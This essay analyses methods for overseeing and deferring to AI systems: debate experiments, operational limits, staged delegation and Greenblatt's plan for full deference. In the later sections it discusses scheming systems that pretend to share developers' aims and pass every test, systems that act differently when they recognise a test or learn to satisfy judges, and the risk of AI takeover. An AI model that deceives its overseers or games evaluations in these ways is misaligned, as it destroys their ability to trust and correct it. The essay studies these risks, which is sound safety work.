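Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. An honest prover with a stable argument, made of claims it can defend, can always win. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument isn't stable, and it needs only about as much computing power as its opponent. When no stable argument is available, the method rejects the answer even if it is right. Its costs therefore include lost correct answers. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later corrected it, a reminder that people can also miss errors in a proof.)

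This method uses stated probabilities in oversight again, but more safely, because a capable opponent is rewarded for finding errors in them. It still doesn't guarantee the right answer to a particular new question. If training succeeds, the prover answers almost all questions from a given distribution correctly, but it could still fail on the few novel ones, as in the invented record of 1,000 answers. The results also assume that people judge the final, simple claims correctly and that training leads both systems to play well.

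### Do debates help the judges?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier debate experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In those experiments, debate helped most reliably when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

One study of AI debate used pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three rounds, without any text hidden from the judges. The judges, who were not experts, each chose a statement before and after reading a debate. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI consultant that had been told which statement to defend.

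| Judges and method | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. The improvement among human judges is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because they had only two options and, in the main test, started below the 50% they would have got by guessing. A debate that merely confused them could have raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 50%, more than half of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with about 92 judges, which would make the sampling error about 5 points. If so, we can't distinguish their final accuracy of 57.6%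 from guessing either.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate would do better on a different question about the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and they describe this as a benefit that carries over, but with a p-value of 1.0 the result is no evidence of a real effect. This is unfortunate because people would need the benefit to carry over to related questions if they could debate only some of a system's answers.

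The AI judges gave mixed results, which matters because developers would probably use AI judges for most debates during training. Adding more judges didn't help significantly. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the reverse was true.

Skilled debaters may also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used 68 AI-written dialogues about detective mysteries with known culprits. They added rhetorical tricks such as long-windedness and anchoring (making an early suggestion that pulls later judgments towards it), and found that manipulative rhetoric affected people's verdicts. Detective stories are very different from disputes about software, but there is no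 obvious reason why people would be harder to mislead on a subject they understand less well.

Debate is currently a promising way to help people find errors, but a weak basis for trusting an answer that nobody can check another way. It could be reliable if the theory's assumptions held, but experiments suggest that real judges are still far from meeting them.

### Staying within tested conditions

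Overseers can also limit a system to conditions where it already has a track record. Developers of automated vehicles declare an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. It might cover certain mapped streets in daylight, at low speeds and without snow. Outside those conditions, a person has to drive or the vehicle has to stop safely.

If a vehicle is limited to the conditions it was tested in, its record applies to the cases it will encounter. In the invented record, such a limit would exclude the novel questions, on which the system was badly overconfident. But people would also lose the system's help in new situations, where they may want it most.

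The approach assumes that the designers listed the conditions that matter. Even a good list leaves untested combinations. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, so a vehicle may have driven often in rain, at dusk and near roadworks, but never in all three at once. Developers have to assume that a combination of familiar conditions won't produce an unfamiliar problem. Defenders of deference make the same assumption about new questions with familiar parts.

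Someone also has to notice when the conditions no longer apply. A car can measure its speed and location, but judging whether a legal question resembles the ones in a chatbot's record is much harder. A system that asks for help in unfamiliar cases has to recognize those cases first.

Oversight that relies on stopping an AI system also needs a safe way to stop it. A self-driving car can usually pull over, but a system that controls a power grid during a storm has no equally safe way to stop.

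### How sure do we need to be?

Limits on use reduce the chance of error. Another option is to reduce the harm from each error, so that people need less confidence before they act. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 unit, acting on a wrong answer loses $L$ units, and doing nothing gains nothing. If $p$ is the true probability that the answer is right, acting is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

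If acting on a right answer gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses four, acting is worthwhile on average only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. An answer with a stated confidence of 90% passes this threshold, and if that confidence is accurate, acting on it gains 0.5 units on average. If such answers are really right only 33% of the time, acting on them loses 0.67 × 4 − 0.33, or 2.35 units on average.

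If people can reverse most of the damage, so that a wrong answer loses only 0.4 units, the threshold falls to about 29%. Acting is worthwhile even at 33% accuracy, with an average gain of about 0.06 units. The system is as overconfident as before, but its overconfidence no longer leads to the wrong decision.

A software company can release a change to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies a similar idea to AI systems. It proposes giving top priority to safeguards that would let developers correct course after building or releasing a model with harmful goals, and compares them to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

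People can reverse an error only if they notice it in time. Suppose they catch 90% of the wrong answers, reducing the loss from each to 0.4 units, while the rest lose the full 4 units. The average loss per error is then 0.76 units, and the threshold rises to 43%. The system with 33% accuracy now loses about 0.18 units per decision, and would break even only if people caught more than 97% of its errors. Reversibility therefore helps much less when people can't check the answers, even if they could easily undo an action once they knew it was wrong.

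### Delegating in stages

Overseers can also use low-risk decisions to build a track record for an AI system. A company might first let the system draft replies to customers, then send routine ones, and later approve small refunds. At each stage, the company can compare the results with what it expected before allowing the system to do more.

A simple rule shows how much a run of successes could justify. As in the earlier calculation about flawless records, we can take the lowest success rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time. Putting that rate into the decision rule gives the largest loss worth risking for a gain of 1:

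| Independent successes in a row | Lowest plausible success rate | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 74% | 2.9 |
| 30 | 90% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 97% | 33 |
| 300 | 99% | 100 |

The acceptable loss is about a third of the number of successes, so a decision with ten times as much at stake requires about ten times as many successes. A system that is right 33% of the time would get past even the first row only 0.4% of the time, whatever confidence it stated. This rule is deliberately cautious, and someone with other evidence of the system's accuracy could reasonably require fewer successes.

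The weak point is the step from one stage to the next, because successes are evidence mainly about the tasks in the current stage. A hundred good replies to customers are weak evidence that a system can negotiate a merger. Stages work best when each differs only slightly from the last and the company learns the outcomes quickly. They work badly when a system behaves differently depending on the stakes, for instance because it has learned that small errors go unpunished, and no number of low-risk successes can rule this out.

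Tallinn and Ngo argue in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that supervision has to continue after training. They want developers to build AI systems that carry out the tasks people give them but have no lasting goals beyond those tasks. They think such systems will remain trustworthy only if people keep monitoring and evaluating them. But a system that has to wait for human decisions is slower and can lose to a rival that doesn't wait, as has already happened to a limited extent in high-frequency trading. Competition can therefore push companies to skip stages of supervision, even when those stages are working.

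### Deferring on work that nobody can check

All of these methods depend on people being able to check something, whether a formal statement, a simple claim or the result of an early stage. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what to do when that isn't possible. He expects that as AI systems improve, it will become increasingly impractical for people to avoid deferring to them. He uses "full deference" to mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building safe successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions.

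Much of this work has poor feedback. If an AI system recommends a strategy for managing the risks of AI, people may not learn whether the strategy was good until it is too late to change it. Greenblatt therefore wants systems that have good judgment without needing frequent correction, and that really try to do good work even when nobody can tell good work from bad. He suggests deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to oversee and more likely to deceive people.

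His plan relies mainly on testing how the systems behave. He proposes several kinds of test:

- **Comparable fields.** Developers could remove part of a well-understood field, such as string theory, from a system's training data and see whether it makes sensible progress on its own.
- **Unpublished research.** Some organizations have conceptual research that they never released. Developers could see whether a system reproduces or improves on it.
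- **Real work.** People could give the system smaller pieces of the work they plan to delegate and watch how it does.
- **Exams and traps.** Short tests could measure particular skills, or give the system an easy opportunity to cheat.
- **Forecasting without practice.** Developers could ask a system that has never trained on forecasting to predict events as well as it can, with large resources. A good result would suggest that it can organize difficult work by itself.

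The most important tests measure how behaviour changes as checking gets harder. Developers could train several systems with different amounts of human oversight, on tasks of different lengths, then test them all on tasks that better-informed judges can score. If the systems trained with weak oversight did almost as well as the others, that would be some evidence that good behaviour doesn't depend on people catching every mistake. If they did much worse, developers should expect similar problems on tasks that nobody can check. This is one of the few proposals for detecting a system that has learned to satisfy its judges instead of finding the truth, but developers would still have to extrapolate beyond the tasks they could score.

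According to Greenblatt, the length of a project is less of an obstacle than judging the result. If developers planned to defer to an AI for five months, they could run a one-month trial first. A system working at 50 times human speed would do about four years' worth of human work in that month, and the real project would be only five times as long as the trial. But checking several years' worth of philosophical or strategic work could take people many months or even years.

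He doesn't expect the tests to provide high confidence, and he says he is very uncertain how anyone would estimate the chance that deference would go well. Still, he guesses that the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks after a good start and with about a month's lead over outside dangers. That figure is a personal judgment unsupported by comparable scored cases, so it warrants the same caution as a 90% estimate from an AI system.

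### The assumption about deception

The plan also assumes that developers have already dealt with *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own. Greenblatt makes the same assumption about other causes of misleading tests, including tampering with the training data and systems that behave differently when they recognize a test.

Greenblatt's way of dividing the problem is reasonable, but much depends on the part he sets aside, the possibility of scheming. Suppose that 10% of the systems a developer might train are schemers and that they all pass every test, while only half of the honest systems pass. Then 18% of the systems that pass will be schemers. The tests have removed incompetent systems, as intended, but they have also nearly doubled the share of dishonest ones. Greenblatt himself thinks that ruling out scheming is most of the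 difficulty in reaching a high level of assurance, such as 95%.

Even if no system is scheming, tests can mislead developers who keep adjusting a system until it passes. One recommendation is to set some tests aside during this process to check for the problem, and to prefer methods that developers have some reason to think will work. Both are standard practice in machine learning, and both are harder when time is short.

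### From tested work to delegated work

Under an earlier proposal for handing safety research to AI systems, developers should hand over a task when the AI systems are at least as trustworthy as the people they would replace and more capable in every way that matters to the task. This standard is relative, so developers don't have to decide whether deference is safe in absolute terms. Human researchers also make mistakes, leak secrets and tell their colleagues what they want to hear, so keeping people in charge isn't automatically safer.

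Both proposals include tests on withheld research and a plan for the first AI systems to help make later ones safer. The earlier proposal focuses mainly on whether a system is faking good behaviour, on the grounds that one that isn't will probably behave as well on the delegated task as it did on similar tests. Greenblatt gives more attention to a system that is honest but not good enough at confusing, open-ended work. His concern seems justified, because a system can do such work badly without deceiving anyone.

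The main objection to both is the size of the step from the tests to the real task. People might be able to judge three months' worth of work, but they want to delegate decades' worth. Under the earlier proposal, AI systems could take this step gradually. A system that people trust with three months of work would help to build and check one that can do six months, which would then help to build and check one that can do a year. Seven doublings would reach 32 years. No single step would be very large, so a sudden change in behaviour would be surprising unless the system had been faking.

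Small steps can still add up to a large error. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of preserving good behaviour, all seven would succeed only about 70% of the time. To reach 95% overall, each would need a success rate of about 99.3%. Supporters reply that errors needn't accumulate, because each generation of systems would look for them and correct them. That could be true, but nobody knows how large an error the systems could correct, and systems that share a blind spot would pass it on without detecting it.

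The first step has another problem. If people can't tell good strategic advice from bad, it isn't clear how their judgments could teach or select a system that gives good advice. The proposed solution is to train the system to imitate how careful people change their minds in response to evidence, then let it continue that process for longer than any person could. People would then check how the system reasons instead of checking its conclusions. This helps if good reasoning over three months leads to good reasoning over thirty years, which is again an assumption about cases nobody has scored.

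### When waiting is costly

So far, doing nothing has cost nothing. In an emergency, it can be the worst option. Suppose that a new disease is spreading and an AI system recommends a treatment that doctors have no time to test. If waiting costs $W$ units, acting is better when

$$p - (1-p)L > -W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L-W}{1+L}$$

With $L$ at 4, the threshold falls from 80% when waiting loses nothing to 20% when it loses 3 units. Doctors should then follow a system that is right 33% of the time, because acting loses 2.35 units on average and waiting loses 3. They still shouldn't believe the system if it states 90% confidence, because they would then expect the treatment to work and might not prepare for its failure, which will happen two times out of three.

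Greenblatt makes a similar argument about AI development. If developers have very little time and can't gain more, he thinks hurriedly deferring to AI systems is probably their best option, despite the huge risks. In an extreme case, he thinks this could make sense even if the systems were probably scheming. He would much prefer to slow down, and describes what testing might look like if developers had a few years instead of a few months.

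People who refuse to defer to an AI system until it has a good record therefore have to consider what they lose by waiting. If a rival with weaker safeguards would act anyway, waiting may not prevent the danger. People could also defer only in part, by keeping the strategic decisions for themselves and delegating the research, or by working alongside the AI systems for as long as any failure would be easy to notice and repair.

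But the loss from waiting is also an estimate about an unprecedented situation, and a wrong estimate can reverse the decision. If waiting actually loses 1 unit instead of 3, the threshold is 60%, and following the system at 33% accuracy loses 1.35 units more than waiting would. The people making the estimate may also have a reason to exaggerate. Greenblatt warns that a company's leaders might prefer a 90% chance of building superhuman AI themselves, with a 30% risk that it takes over, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk. An estimate from someone outside the company would help, although that person would have no record of similar cases to rely on either.
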